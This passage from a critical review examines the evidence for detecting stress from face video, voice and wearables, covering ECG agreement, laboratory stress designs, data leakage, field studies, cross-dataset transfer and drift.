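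*Your blush gives you away* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much weaker agreement. The researchers filmed people with a laptop's built-in camera during a 20-minute questionnaire. They suggest that agreement may have been weaker because participants could move a little and because the software calculated heart rate over six-second windows, which smooths away much of the variation between beats.

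They also found that stricter quality control improved the camera's agreement with the ECG. With their loosest filter, which kept 337 recordings, the correlation was 0.84 for heart rate and 0.20 for RMSSD. With the strictest, which kept 61, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.49. Even after they discarded more than four-fifths of the recordings, the camera's RMSSD matched the ECG's only moderately.

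Filtering does not always help much. In *The Evaluation of Remote Monitoring Technology Across Participants With Different Skin Tones*, a 2023 study of 94 people, the camera's RMSSD was off by 22 ms on average. Keeping only the 207 clearest of 332 samples reduced the error to 21 ms. The average bias was 1.4 ms because readings that were too high and too low almost cancelled out, so a camera's average for a group can be nearly right even when many people's readings are badly wrong.

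Odinaev and colleagues at the Hong Kong company PanopticAI found that recording conditions affected accuracy too. Their RMSSD errors were 10 to 11 ms on two sets of uncompressed, evenly lit videos, but 15 and 22 ms on two sets of compressed videos with dim or uneven lighting. Before the researchers removed recordings with a suspect reference signal, the errors on the two harder sets were 41 and 93 ms. Removing faulty references is sensible, but they also discarded every recording in which something covered the face, even for a moment, and an everyday app would have to handle such recordings.

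### Heart rate in a browser and on a handheld phone

Recent results are better for heart rate alone, at least when people sit still. *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* (Finotti, Di Lernia and Tsakiris, 2026) recorded 18 people through a web browser, using only daylight, while an ECG ran alongside. Across 179 videos, the correlation with the ECG was 0.97 and the limits of agreement were −7.36 to 4.37 beats a minute.

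Finotti and colleagues found that pulse readings from longer videos were more accurate. The average error was 3.40 beats a minute for 10-second videos, 2.15 for 25 seconds, 1.48 for 45 seconds and 0.81 for 100 seconds. PulsePause's check lasts five seconds, half the length of the shortest videos they tested.

In Finotti and colleagues' new study, an experimenter supervised every recording and rescheduled sessions when the room was too dark. In their earlier study, people filmed themselves with written instructions about light and position, and many still used rooms that were too dark or too bright. The researchers think this explains why accuracy was lower in that study. The new sample included nobody with darker skin, and they did not measure heart rate variability.

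Measuring pulse accurately is much harder with handheld phones. Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*, tested a method that tracks heart rate from moment to moment, assuming that the rate cannot jump suddenly. The tests compared its estimates with finger pulse sensor readings in 218 existing recordings of 111 people. The average error was between 1.1 and 2.1 beats a minute on the three datasets without mobile video, but 8.4 on handheld phone clips of 47 heart patients and 8.5 on mobile videos of two people in varied light and motion.

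An error of 8 beats a minute could hide a real rise in heart rate or create a false one. Part of the error may be avoidable, because Mishra's software looked for skin in a fixed box in the middle of the picture instead of tracking the face. But the standard POS formula, given the same box, had a larger error on the patients' clips, 10.5 beats a minute. Mishra considers the results on phone video far from good enough for clinical use unless the software can withhold doubtful readings.

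Mishra also tested withholding low-confidence readings. Across all five datasets, the average error on 10-second windows was 4.06 beats a minute. It fell to 2.33 when the software withheld the least confident fifth, and to 1.43 when it withheld half. Withholding readings therefore makes heart-rate estimates more accurate but leaves gaps in the record. The gaps may matter most in stress monitoring, because people who are arguing, pacing or rubbing their face give poor signals, and the withheld readings may include many of the stressful moments.

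### Why a match with the ECG is not a stress test

These comparisons test only whether the camera recovers the heartbeat. It recovers average heart rate in a still, well-lit person, but mostly fails to recover an individual's RMSSD, and on a handheld phone even heart rate is unreliable. Good agreement with the heart recording rules out one way a stress detector could fail, while poor agreement is a strong reason to distrust any score based on that measure.

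A system can measure the pulse accurately but misjudge stress, or measure it poorly and still judge stress correctly. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on their camera measurements, and it detected "cognitive stress" with 77% accuracy. It relied mainly on SDNN and RMSSD, which had agreed poorly with the ECG. It may have detected real changes in these measures despite the noise, or it may have learned from something else, such as people fidgeting more as the questionnaire went on. Its F1 score of 0.86 also suggests that roughly 71 of every 77 correct answers were in a single class, so favouring the more common answer could account for much of its accuracy.

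By contrast, the camera tracked heart rate well in Woelk and colleagues' picture task. Both the ECG and the camera showed that heart rate began to recover after a picture of an object appeared but kept falling after an injury or an erotic scene. Neither showed a clear difference between responses to injuries and erotic scenes, though most people would find only the injuries distressing.

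## Laboratory stress experiments

Most of the evidence that software can detect stress from a face or voice comes from experiments in which researchers cause the stress themselves. They record people at rest or during an easy task, and again during the Trier Social Stress Test, a Stroop test or difficult mental arithmetic. They label the first recordings "calm" and the second "stressed", train a classifier on some of them, and measure how often it labels the rest correctly.

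This design lets researchers know when the stressor began, control the room and the light, and check with questionnaires or saliva samples that the procedure worked. But stressful tasks often make people talk and move more than calm ones do. Stress researchers can avoid this difference by matching the calm condition to the stressful one. In *Smelling the romantic partner's natural body odor*, for example, the control condition followed the same procedure as the TSST except for the social evaluation. Many detection studies use a quiet rest period instead.

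### An early result from a good camera

In *Remote measurement of cognitive stress via heart rate variability* (2014), the camera study mentioned earlier, McDuff, Gontarek and Picard tested a classifier on people whose data had not been used to train it. It scored 60% with heart rate alone and 85% with heart rate variability and breathing rate, where guessing would have scored 50%.

The sample was very small. If ten people each supplied one calm and one stressful recording, for instance, the difference between 60% and 85% accuracy would be only five correctly classified recordings. The better classifier also used breathing rate, so heart rate variability may not account for all of its accuracy. The equipment was unusually good. Nasser and colleagues treat the study as a best case because the camera's correlation with a contact sensor was 1.0 for heart rate and 0.93 for two measures of variability.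 The RMSSD correlations in the previous section were far lower.

Two years later, in *COGCAM*, McDuff, Hernandez and colleagues (2016) tested a similar system on ten people from three metres away. The volunteers did a ball-control task and a card-sorting task on a computer, in random order. If the stressful task had always come last, its effects could have been confused with those of tiredness or sitting for longer. Changes in heart rate variability revealed stress better than heart rate or breathing rate did, but ten people are too few to show how well the method would work for others.

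### Same task, different feelings

A harder test is to give everyone the same task and use the software to identify who found it stressful. Ciharova, Amarti and colleagues (2025) did this with an online TSST in *Machine-learning detection of stress severity expressed on a continuous scale*. Students at a Dutch university sat in a cubicle and watched a calming video of islands, then joined a video call with an experimenter and two interviewers. The students did not know that the interviewers were actors filmed beforehand. They prepared a presentation about their strengths and weaknesses, gave it, did the TSST's arithmetic task, and watched a video of islands again. After each stage they rated their distress from 0 to 100.

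The researchers wanted 100 participants but got 42, and technical faults left only 28 to 31 usable recordings per stage. They extracted 1,455 measurements per person from the presentation: 570 from the face, 790 from the sound of the voice, 64 word counts and 31 from sensors on the body, including an ECG. With so many measurements and so few people, some will correlate with the ratings by chance. To limit this problem, the team left out each person in turn, chose the 30 measurements most strongly correlated with the ratings in the other participants' data, and used them to predict the rating of the person left out.

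The software predicted the ratings poorly. At best, with all the inputs combined during the presentation, it explained about 15% of the variation in ratings. In 13 of the 15 combinations of stage and input, its predictions were worse than giving everyone the average rating.

After seeing those results, the researchers tried the easier task of predicting whether each person rated their distress above 50. The table gives the number of correct predictions out of 31. Nobody spoke while preparing, so there were no voice or word data from that stage.

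| Input | Preparing | Presenting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and body sensors | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Face, voice and words | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| Everything | 14 | 21 | 13 |
| Always the commoner answer | 20 | 17 | 20 |

The accuracy of "up to .71" in the paper's summary comes from the middle column, where the software classified 22 of 31 people correctly. Only two of the nine results are better than always guessing the more common answer. During the arithmetic, the software identified at most one of the 11 stressed students. Even the .71 is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 84%, which includes the 55% achieved by always guessing the more common answer.

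Ciharova and colleagues suggest that the presentation worked best because people could choose their own words. Adding the ECG and other body sensors lowered the score from 22 to 21. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit from heart data, but inaccurate pulse readings did not limit this system's performance.

In the speech experiment by Shelke and colleagues, described earlier, the software also did only slightly better than always giving the more common answer.

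### Two scores from the same faces

Scores based on task labels tend to look better. FUSE, the face-video system from the opening section, reached 69.44% at best, and *UNWIND* (Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.02%. Neither result independently confirms the other, because both papers use the same 58 volunteers, the same 12 test participants and the same network design. Every setting in UNWIND scored within one percentage point of the matching setting in FUSE. The main difference is that FUSE left out a relaxing video that UNWIND counted as neutral.

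The seven settings vary only in how many frames the network receives, from all 3,600 in a two-minute recording to one in 30. Test scores in UNWIND ranged from 60.91% to 70.02% with no clear pattern, which suggests that chance accounts for several points of any one score. As with FUSE, the setting that did best on the separate validation group did not get the highest test score; it scored 66.38%.

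The top-scoring setting used one frame in 15, or two frames a second. That is too slow to follow a heart beating 70 times a minute, which requires more than two frames per beat. The network therefore almost certainly used something that changes more slowly than the pulse, such as expression, head position or how often the mouth was open.

The researchers also tested the network on each person in turn after training it on the others, and accuracy rose to 80.04%. Part of the gain may come from having more people to learn from, up to 57 instead of 38, but part may come from using the one-in-15 setting, which the researchers already knew had done best on 12 of the same people. Always answering "stress" would have been right 55% of the time, since six of each person's 11 recordings were stressful.

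On the original split, an earlier system that used skin conductance, a measure of sweating, scored 70.97%, about the same as the video system. Their similar scores don't show that the task labels captured stress, because both systems were trained to reproduce those same labels.

### Detecting the task instead of the stress

Ciharova and colleagues analysed each stage of their experiment separately, so the software could not rely on whether participants were talking. Testing whether it could distinguish the island video from the presentation could have been misleading, because it could have scored almost perfectly by detecting lip movement alone.

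Movement can give a classifier a less obvious shortcut. People doing hard sums may fidget or lean towards the screen, which makes the pulse signal noisier. If this happens mostly during the stressful task, the classifier can learn to treat noise as a sign of stress. It would then score well by detecting errors in the pulse measurement rather than changes in the pulse.

The network could also use light from the screen to recognise some stressful tasks. In the dataset behind FUSE and UNWIND, the stressful tasks included videos of accidents and heights, which cast changing colours onto the viewer's face. None of the four neutral tasks in FUSE involved watching a video. This shortcut is less useful in UNWIND, which also includes a relaxing video. Neither paper reports results for each task, so readers cannot tell whether the network relied on screen light, speech or real signs of stress.

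### Controlled tests of the voice

People also change between two recordings simply because they have done the task before. *Voice as objective biomarker of stress* (Menne, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) included a control group that shows this effect. The study randomly assigned 82 adults to two groups, and everyone held a hand in water for up to three minutes. The 43 people in the stress group had water at 3 to 5 °C, a researcher watched them throughout, and they believed a camera was filming them. The 39 people in the control group had pleasantly warm water and no camera. Everyone read the same 20 short sentences into a phone before and after.

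Cortisol rose in the cold-water group and fell in the warm-water group, so the stressor worked. But both groups read faster and paused for less time on the second reading, probably because they had got used to the sentences. Without the warm-water group, the researchers could easily have mistaken this practice effect for an effect of stress, and a classifier trained to separate "before" readings from "after" readings could have been detecting practice rather than stress.

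The team then trained five kinds of model to predict which water a person had been given from the change in their voice, keeping each person's recordings together when splitting the data. The best model had an AUC of 0.55. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen stressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen unstressed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Some voice features varied weakly with cortisol. In the cold-water group, the strongest correlation was with loudness, at −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The negative direction is puzzling because the group as a whole spoke more loudly after the cold water, yet the people whose cortisol rose most tended to show smaller increases in loudness.

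Menne and colleagues still consider speech a promising tool for measuring stress in real time. Some of them work for ki:elements, a speech-analysis company, but the design of this one experiment also gives reasons not to dismiss the idea. Short scripted sentences leave little room for expression, and the second reading came after the cold water, when some of the stress may have passed.

Another experiment used freer speech and got clearer results. In *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, Kappen, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2024) asked 66 young adults to describe a screenshot of a task they had just finished. On one day the task was a ball-tossing game in which the other players, secretly run by a computer, began to leave the participant out. On another day it was arithmetic against a shrinking time limit, while a display showed how far participants lagged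 behind other people. Each task also had a calm version without the exclusion or pressure.

After the pressured arithmetic, people felt more stressed and spoke faster and at a higher pitch. Being left out of the ball game worsened their mood but changed none of the six voice measures. A voice detector might therefore pick up pressure but not hurt feelings. The calm version of the arithmetic always came first, so practice could have contributed to the voice changes, although the ball game followed the same order and produced none. Kappen and colleagues compared averages and did not test whether software could identify which individuals were stressed.

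Higher pitch is the most consistent sign of stress in the voice. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, a 2025 review, found it in 15 of 19 studies and a fall in pitch in one of the other four. Voice alone still detects stress only moderately well. On StressID, a laboratory dataset, it scored 66% in the original study and 70% in *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (2026).

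### The same person in training and test

Software can also score well by recognising people rather than by detecting stress. If researchers label each volunteer from a questionnaire, cut the videos into clips and shuffle the clips before splitting them into training and test data, every face appears in both sets. A network that has learned to link one woman's face with the label "stressed" will label her test clips correctly, but that link is useless for a stranger. This is called identity leakage, and it may partly explain why Morshed and colleagues' workplace system did so much worse on new workers.

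Task labels give some protection, because the same face appears under both labels, but samples from one recording can still end up in both the training and test sets. UNWIND mentions an earlier system that divided each two-minute recording into eight 15-second samples. If researchers shuffled such samples and put 80% of them into training, almost every test sample would have a training sample from the same recording, with the same light, clothes, posture and label. The chance of having none is roughly 0.2^7, or about 1 in 78,000. Keeping all of a person's recordings on one side of the split prevents the model from being tested on faces or recordings it was trained on.

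Dividing recordings into clips can also make a study look bigger than it is. Ciharova and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments with accuracies of up to 100% and 85%. The first used 108 data points from 21 people, and the second used 1,271 from 20 people. Even when training and test data are properly separated, a thousand clips of 20 people provide little evidence about how other people will react.

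### Posed emotion

Some studies use acted expressions instead of inducing stress. Ciharova and colleagues describe a study in which actors mimicked basic emotions and psychologists rated the photographs from "non-stressed" to "very stressed". Software reproduced the ratings almost perfectly, with an r² of 0.98. This result did not depend on the actors being stressed, because the software learned to match psychologists' judgements of posed faces. Actors may also exaggerate their expressions, which makes them easier to read.

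Research on emotion in speech indirectly suggests how much this matters. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on software for emergency calls, reports that one team's emotion recogniser was right 63% of the time on IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations between actors, but only 45.6% on real emergency calls. Poor phone audio may explain part of the drop.

In *Stress can be detected during emotion-evoking smartphone use*, Rupp, Kumar and colleagues (2025) analysed videos of 69 adults who really were stressed but whose expressions were still posed. The participants were using a smartphone stress-reduction programme. The screen showed statements such as "I always have to be perfect", and they responded by displaying an emotion that the researchers had assigned, such as anger or joy. An experimenter told them whether they had done it correctly. At the start of the study, participants had reported how stressed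 they felt at that moment and completed the PSS-10, a version of the Perceived Stress Scale scored from 0 to 40. The researchers used software to try to predict both measures from the videos.

The paper's title overstates its results. On test data, the better model's PSS-10 estimates were off by 4.16 points on average. The results section gives a much smaller error of 0.82 points and an R² of 0.94, meaning the model explained 94% of the variation, but those figures probably describe the model's training data.

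The published numbers imply an R² of roughly 0.26 on test data. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the scores, so an R² of 0.94 with a mean squared error of 2.07 implies a variance of about 34.5. The estimate for test data uses that variance and the test mean squared error of 25.65. If the scores followed a bell curve with that variance, guessing the mean score for everyone would be off by about 4.7 points on average, so predictions from the face videos were only half a point closer.

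Rupp and colleagues' results may overstate how accurate their models are. They cut 1,315 features down to 750 before training, and if they used everybody's stress scores to choose them, information about the test answers leaked into the models. They also do not state whether they kept all of each person's videos in either the training set or the test set. Because they recruited only people with a PSS-10 score of at least 19, they could not test whether the software distinguishes stressed people from calm ones. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that spontaneous expressions may differ from prescribed ones.

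### How strong the evidence is across studies

Many of these weaknesses are common. Of the 20 camera-pulse studies that Nasser and colleagues reviewed in August 2026, six had no body measurement to compare with the camera's readings. Another five relied on wristband readings from a single shared dataset, and only two used an ECG. Only four explicitly reported testing the effects of movement, lighting or video streaming, and only five reported a subject-independent test.

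The reviewers rank the studies on a "validity ladder" with four tiers. The lowest tier is for studies that rely only on task labels or self-reports. Studies rank higher for comparing the camera with a trusted heart or pulse sensor, checking signal quality and testing on new people. Most are in the lower or middle tiers, and high accuracy does not raise a study's rank. One system in the lowest tier was right 80% of the time by combining the pulse with images of the face, but its developers had no body measurement to confirm that the pulse detected by the camera was real.

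The ladder is mainly a guide to measurement validity. A study could reach the top even if participants talked only in the stressful condition. The ladder also suits systems presented as using the pulse. FUSE and UNWIND are not presented that way, so a comparison with an ECG would be less useful for testing them than calm tasks that closely match the stressful ones.

Nasser and colleagues also judge whether stress estimates are justified in particular settings:

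| Setting | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Seated and still in a laboratory | Defensible, mainly for heart rate |
| Stress tasks in a laboratory | Conditional on quality checks and a contact sensor |
| Online meetings | Conditional on similar safeguards |
| Webcam monitoring in the wild, without validation | Not defensible |

"Not defensible" here means a high risk that the score reflects confounds or unreliable heart rate variability. The reviewers would limit such a system to heart rate and coarse trends. They base this verdict on two studies that had neither a body reference nor a check on signal quality. The verdict is a good reason to distrust an unvalidated webcam product, but it does not prove that everyday monitoring can never work.

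The proposed minimum requirements for a defensible claim include recordings of at least 120 seconds for heart rate variability and software that discards poor segments. Developers would also have to compare the camera with a trusted sensor at least once, test on new people, and support task labels with self-reports or body measurements. These requirements are described as "not absolute thresholds". A two-minute recording of someone arguing in a dim room could easily be less accurate than a one-minute recording of the same person sitting quietly by a window.

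## Studies in daily life and across datasets

In daily life, the room, device, person and source of stress can all differ from those in the laboratory. Few studies have tested how well camera or voice detectors work under these changes. Some test whether software can identify the more stressed people in a group, while others test whether it can tell one person's stressful hours from their calm ones. If the older workers in a sample have both lower heart rate variability and harder jobs, for example, a system could rank people by stress fairly well but still be no use for telling any of them when to take a break.

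The most direct webcam test of changes within a person is still Morshed and colleagues' four-week study of remote workers, which set a separate cut-off for each worker. Its system did no better than random guessing on new workers.

### Three months of webcam data

Ferreira, Marinheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Challenges in Video-Based Health Monitoring*, asked 46 knowledge workers to run monitoring software on their own computers for three months. The software estimated heart rate, blinking and emotional expression through the webcam and kept no video. Workers switched it on and off themselves, and later chose whether to send the encrypted measurements to the researchers.

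The researchers expected up to 720,000 minutes of data and got about 114,656, a loss of 84%. They also give an adjusted loss of 42%, based on four hours of active computer use a day. The paper does not show how they reached the 42% figure, which implies an expected total of only about 198,000 minutes. If the original total was based on eight-hour days, halving it would still leave 68% of the data missing.

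The final dataset covers 28 of the 46 people. On average, each supplied about 68 hours of data, or little more than an hour per working day.

Many of the losses had mundane causes. Only one program can usually use a webcam at a time, so the software could not record during video calls. Six people could not take part properly because their jobs involved too much video conferencing, other webcam use or field work. Others had trouble synchronising their files, and four sent empty files. The software also lost track of faces when people turned to a second monitor or a colleague, and slow laptops dropped frames.

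The missing calls and conversations probably include some of the day's most stressful moments. Some of the remaining minutes may also be unusable, because the researchers kept any moment when face-detection confidence was above 60%, and software can't always read a pulse from a visible face.

Ferreira and colleagues set out to collect a dataset for detecting stress, but they don't report how accurately it can be detected. Their study is good evidence about coverage, but not about whether the software could have detected stressed people or stressful hours.

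### Stress in online meetings

*Estimating Stress in Online Meetings by Remote Physiological Signal and Behavioral Features* (Sun, Vedernikov and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging accuracy result for cameras outside the laboratory. The study followed 32 Finnish social-service workers who joined 90-minute online meetings from their own computers. Four groups met six times each, and in each meeting a consultant helped the group reflect on the strains of their work.

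The researchers first compared pulse readings from the camera with those from a fingertip sensor. Using the POS formula on 30-second clips, they found an average heart-rate error of 5.13 beats a minute, about three times the lowest error in Woelk and colleagues' well-controlled recordings. The project's final report, *Reducing strain and increasing gain of remote work group meetings* (Pohjola, Sun and colleagues, 2023), gives similar errors of 5.48 for a traditional formula and 5.26 for a newer neural network.

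After each meeting, the workers rated their work stress from 1 to 10. The researchers split the ratings at the median of 7, which gave 36 "high" and 44 "low" recordings, and tested their classifier only on people it had not been trained on. (That precaution applies to the stress classifier. The POS formula involves no training.)

| Input | Correct out of 80 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "low" | 44 | 55% |
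| Head movement and gaze | 56 | 70% |
| Facial expression | 59 | 74% |
| Heart rhythm from the camera | 63 | 79% |
| Heart rhythm from the fingertip sensor | 65 | 81% |
| All camera inputs combined | 66 | 83% |

The camera did almost as well as the fingertip sensor. But with only 80 recordings, the 95% confidence interval for the best camera result runs from about 73% to 89%. The true uncertainty is larger, because that calculation treats the recordings as independent even though many came from the same people.

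According to Pohjola and colleagues, the workers rated the strain of their job around the time of the meeting, so the classifier did not predict how stressed they felt from minute to minute. Everyone also had the same cut-off, so the labels mix differences between people with changes within each person. Someone who answered 8 after every meeting would count as "high" each time. Even when tested on new people, the software could use a trait such as age if that trait was associated with strain in this workforce.

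Differences in how much people talked may also have helped the classifier. The most influential heart measures described the frequency of the heart's rhythms, which speech alters through breathing. Pohjola and colleagues found that workers under more strain rated the meetings as less useful, while those who spoke more rated them as more useful. If strained workers also tended to speak less, the classifier could have been detecting their silence. In the fingertip recordings, heart rate and its variability both rose when people showed emotion, whether positive or negative, which is another reason for caution.

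If every worker had recorded every meeting, there would have been about 190 face videos. The final report lists 93, and the stress analysis used 80. Because of software problems, only the consultants recorded their faces in the first round of meetings. Later recordings were lost or missed because of corrupted files, sick leave and an office move. These gaps occurred even though participants had help that ordinary users would not have. Research assistants helped each participant individually before and after every meeting, and preparations started 20 to 30 minutes early.

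### Face sensing on phones

No study has adequately tested stress detection from face video recorded during ordinary phone use. Research on depression offers indirect evidence that phones can at least collect the data. Neuroscience News' *AI Detects Depression Through Eyes and Facial Cues* describes FacePsy, an open-source system that tracks facial landmarks, eye movements and head gestures while people use their phones. Its developers studied 25 people.

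A much larger study, *Designing an Affective Mobile Probe to Measure Smile Dynamics in Depression* (2026), followed 684 people for 16 weeks. Participants watched short videos meant to make them smile, and the researchers compared their expressions with their answers to a depression questionnaire. The study gathered 2,702 observations, about four per person, which is too few to track hourly changes in stress.

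The researchers also knew what each person was watching, an advantage that passive monitoring lacks. Software running in the background would usually be unable to distinguish a frown at an email from the boss from a frown at a sad film.

### Everyday speech

A convincing test of voice monitoring would record ordinary speech over several weeks, collect repeated stress ratings or cortisol samples, and check whether the software works on new people and detects changes in each person's stress. No adequate study of this kind appears to exist.

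*Insights on Modelling Physiological, Appraisal, and Affective Indicators of Stress* (2022) explains that researchers usually induce stress in a laboratory, partly because recording real stressful episodes intrudes on people's privacy. The paper pairs speech with cortisol during the Trier Social Stress Test and cites earlier work in which software predicted cortisol best for samples taken 10 to 20 minutes after the test, when levels peak. In daily life, people would have to give saliva about that long after a stressful conversation, without knowing in advance when one would happen.

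StressSense, from 2012, was an early system for detecting stress from the voice on a mobile phone, indoors and outdoors. *Early Detection of Mental Stress Using Advanced Neuroimaging and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review, points out that voice analysis can still fail in quiet places, where there is no speech to analyse, and in noisy places, where speech is hard to hear. The review also cites a study of call-centre recordings that separated stressed from unstressed speech with 84% accuracy. Telephone calls avoid part of the problem because people talk a lot and speak close to a microphone.

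Much of the later phone research turned to other signals. *Human Stress Assessment* (2022), another review, cites systems based on phone use, typing and even the weather. Where researchers did keep the microphone, they usually combined it with other sensors. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Smartphone Human Interaction Routine Behavior Task Mining and Modeling*, list three such field studies:

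| People | Duration | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 month | One per person | 63% on average |
| 30 | 8 weeks | One per person | 68% to 72% |
| 35 | 4 months | One for everyone | 55% |

All three also used physical activity and records of phone use, so their accuracy cannot be attributed to voice. Lee and colleagues classify the microphone as a source of contextual information, and it may have contributed little more than a measure of nearby noise or conversation. The personal models predicted changes within one person, while the single model also had to handle differences between people. Without knowing how common the "stressed" label was in each study, it is hard to say whether even 70% accuracy is better than always choosing the more common label.

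*Collecting Prosody in the Wild* (2026) describes a newer approach that uses scripted instead of spontaneous speech. Several times a day, a phone app prompts people to read three sentences aloud in random order, one positive, one negative and one neutral. Because the words are fixed, a change in the voice cannot simply reflect a change of topic, and the app does not need to record private conversations.

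But fixed wording may remove some signs of stress, which could be one reason the best model in Menne and colleagues' cold-water experiment barely beat guessing. The app also lets people skip a recording if they are somewhere noisy or can't talk, so it presumably misses some stressful moments, such as arguments.

### Listening for screams

A scream is easier to detect than ordinary stress because it is loud, short and unlike most other sounds, and listeners can usually agree on whether a clip contains one. Ordinary stress has no distinctive sound, and a stressed person working alone may be silent.

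Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection*, built an app that listens continuously for screams and crying. It splits the sound into two-second samples and runs each through two filters. One separates distress from normal speech, and the other separates distress from background sounds such as traffic, kitchen appliances and television. If a sample passes both, the app sends the audio to the user's friends, who can alert the police.

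Sixteen volunteers recorded about 250 hours of their daily lives on their own phones and could pause whenever they liked. The recordings contained no real screams, so this part of the study could measure only false detections. The software wrongly flagged an average of 0.9% of the two-second samples, or about 16 an hour. One volunteer's recordings produced 1,197 false detections in 13.5 hours, partly because of music and television.

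The researchers cut the number of messages to about one every three hours by having the app ignore further detections until 30 or 60 minutes had passed without one. With this rule, the app would also ignore a real scream that came soon after a false alarm.

The detection rates come from separate tests on screams taken from websites, television and films or performed by student actors. Of the 340 distress samples, 315 were of female voices. The app detected 96% of clean samples. When the researchers mixed the screams with fairly loud background noise, the app detected only 51% at a setting with the same false-alarm rate.

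The paper is from 2026, but the researchers tested the app on phones from 2011 and 2013, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what current audio software could do. Some of its limits have little to do with the software's age. The app cannot distinguish a delighted scream from a terrified one, and the researchers expect a playground to trigger it every time. It detects a kind of sound, and no one has tested it as a measure of stress, either for comparing people or for tracking changes in one person.

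### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Researchers can also simulate new conditions by training software on one group's recordings and testing it on another's. The most detailed recent example, *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection* (Calza-Metre and Borzì, 2026), compared four datasets, all recorded with the Empatica E4, a wristband that measures pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. This evidence is indirect because the recordings came from a wristband instead of a camera or microphone.

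The datasets differ in their people, tasks and labels:

- **WESAD:** 15 students, each recorded for about two hours in a laboratory. The label is the task, either quiet reading or a version of the Trier Social Stress Test.
- **Campanella:** 29 people, each recorded for about 37 minutes in a laboratory. They alternated between rest and stressful tasks, such as building Lego models, doing arithmetic and presenting themselves aloud.
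- **VerBio:** students who gave short speeches to real and virtual audiences, in sessions of about 20 minutes. Four raters judged how stressed they were.
- **AffectiveRoad:** nine people driving for about 85 minutes through traffic around Tunis, while an observer in the back seat rated their stress.

All four compare calmer and more stressful periods in the same person. Calza-Metre and Borzì always tested on people left out of the training data. They dropped stretches of recording with unclear labels and people with almost no periods labelled as stress. The table shows how their neural network's F1 score changed when they trained it on WESAD and tested it on other datasets.

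| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on WESAD only | Trained on WESAD, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 0.96 | – | – |
| Campanella | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| VerBio | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| AffectiveRoad | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

A network that was nearly perfect in its original laboratory setting failed to detect most of its target on the road. Both settings used the same sensor, so a change of device cannot explain the drop in performance. Switching to a new webcam or microphone could reduce performance further.

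Simpler software sometimes transferred better between datasets. Logistic regression trained on WESAD scored 0.77 on Campanella, about the same as when it was trained on Campanella itself. When trained on Campanella, it scored 0.72 on WESAD, down from 0.81 when trained on WESAD itself. Both datasets come from laboratories and use task labels, which probably helped. Calza-Metre and Borzì also cite work showing that software trained on social stress transfers better to other social situations than to mental arithmetic.

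Even some of the higher scores may be less impressive than they look. The paper describes them as averages over the "stress" and "no stress" classes, but some models that were biased towards "no stress" scored exactly zero, which would make sense only if the scores covered the stress class alone. If so, a model that always predicted "stress" would score about 0.66 on the driving data, where 49% of the recording is labelled "stress", compared with 0.69 for the best model trained on that data.

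The adjusted scores in the last column come from fine-tuning, or continuing to train the network on labelled recordings from the new dataset. Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss, but on the driving data it did no better than the best unadjusted model. It also requires reliable labels from the new setting, which a company would have to collect before launching a stress app there.

Accuracy falls similarly when tests move from the laboratory into daily life. Calza-Metre and Borzì cite a wearable study in which accuracy was about 90% in a laboratory test of 24 people and about 70% in a week of daily life with 20 people, who reported their stress repeatedly. Reviews report that wearables are usually 70% to 90% accurate in laboratories and 60% to 80% accurate outside them.

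Hosseini, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable-Based Stress Detection for Real-World Data*, argue that researchers too often blame this gap on noisy signals. They list five other causes: differences between people's bodies, badly aligned timing, missing context, biased labels and the rarity of stress in daily life. A better sensor would do little about most of these. The same problems apply to cameras and microphones, which are also affected by bad light and background noise.

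### Drift over weeks and months

Software that works for someone in January may work less well in June. Lee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change, known together as distribution shift or drift. They write *x* for the measurements and *y* for the stress label.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the measurements, *p*(*x*), but not their relationship to stress, *p*(*y* | *x*). A darker room in winter could have this effect on a webcam. Label shift is a change in how common stress is, *p*(*y*), as might happen during exams. Concept drift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), so the same measurements point to a different level of stress. For instance, someone who starts to need glasses may frown at the screen all day, which would make a lowered brow a weaker sign of stress than before.

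Updates to a phone or app can also make a model less accurate by changing what the software records or how it records it. Developers can retrain the model when they notice the decline, but by then it may have been giving inaccurate scores for some time.

Lee and colleagues tried to avoid drift by choosing more stable inputs. They used logs of what people did in their phone apps, with no audio or video, so their results are only indirect evidence here. Their software identified routine tasks, such as messaging or making a payment, rather than counting the use of each app, because these tasks stay much the same when a person switches apps. Participants labelled each day as stressful or not, and personal models predicted changes within each person. Average accuracy was 75.9% for 16 people followed for about a month and 73.8% for 10 people over about four months.

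The small difference is encouraging, but because the two groups were different people, it does not show that a model trained on data from someone's first month would still be accurate in their fourth. No adequate study of stress detection from face video or voice has followed the same users long enough to measure drift.

### What personal calibration costs

Training on a person's own data usually helps. In a month-long phone study of 25 people, included in Lee and colleagues' comparison, personal models had F1 scores of 77% to 88%, compared with 63% to 83% for a single model for all participants. Morshed and colleagues' webcam system needed about three weeks of personal ratings.

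Answering prompts is a nuisance, and most answers contain little information about high stress. *How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors* (2025) describes a five-day study that sent people 12 prompts a day. Only 2.9% of the responses indicated high stress, and another 11.4% indicated moderate stress. At five responses a day, the rate used in the paper's calculation, a person would report high stress about once a week. Three weeks of calibration would therefore produce 105 ratings but only about three of high stress, the state that is most important for the software to recognise.

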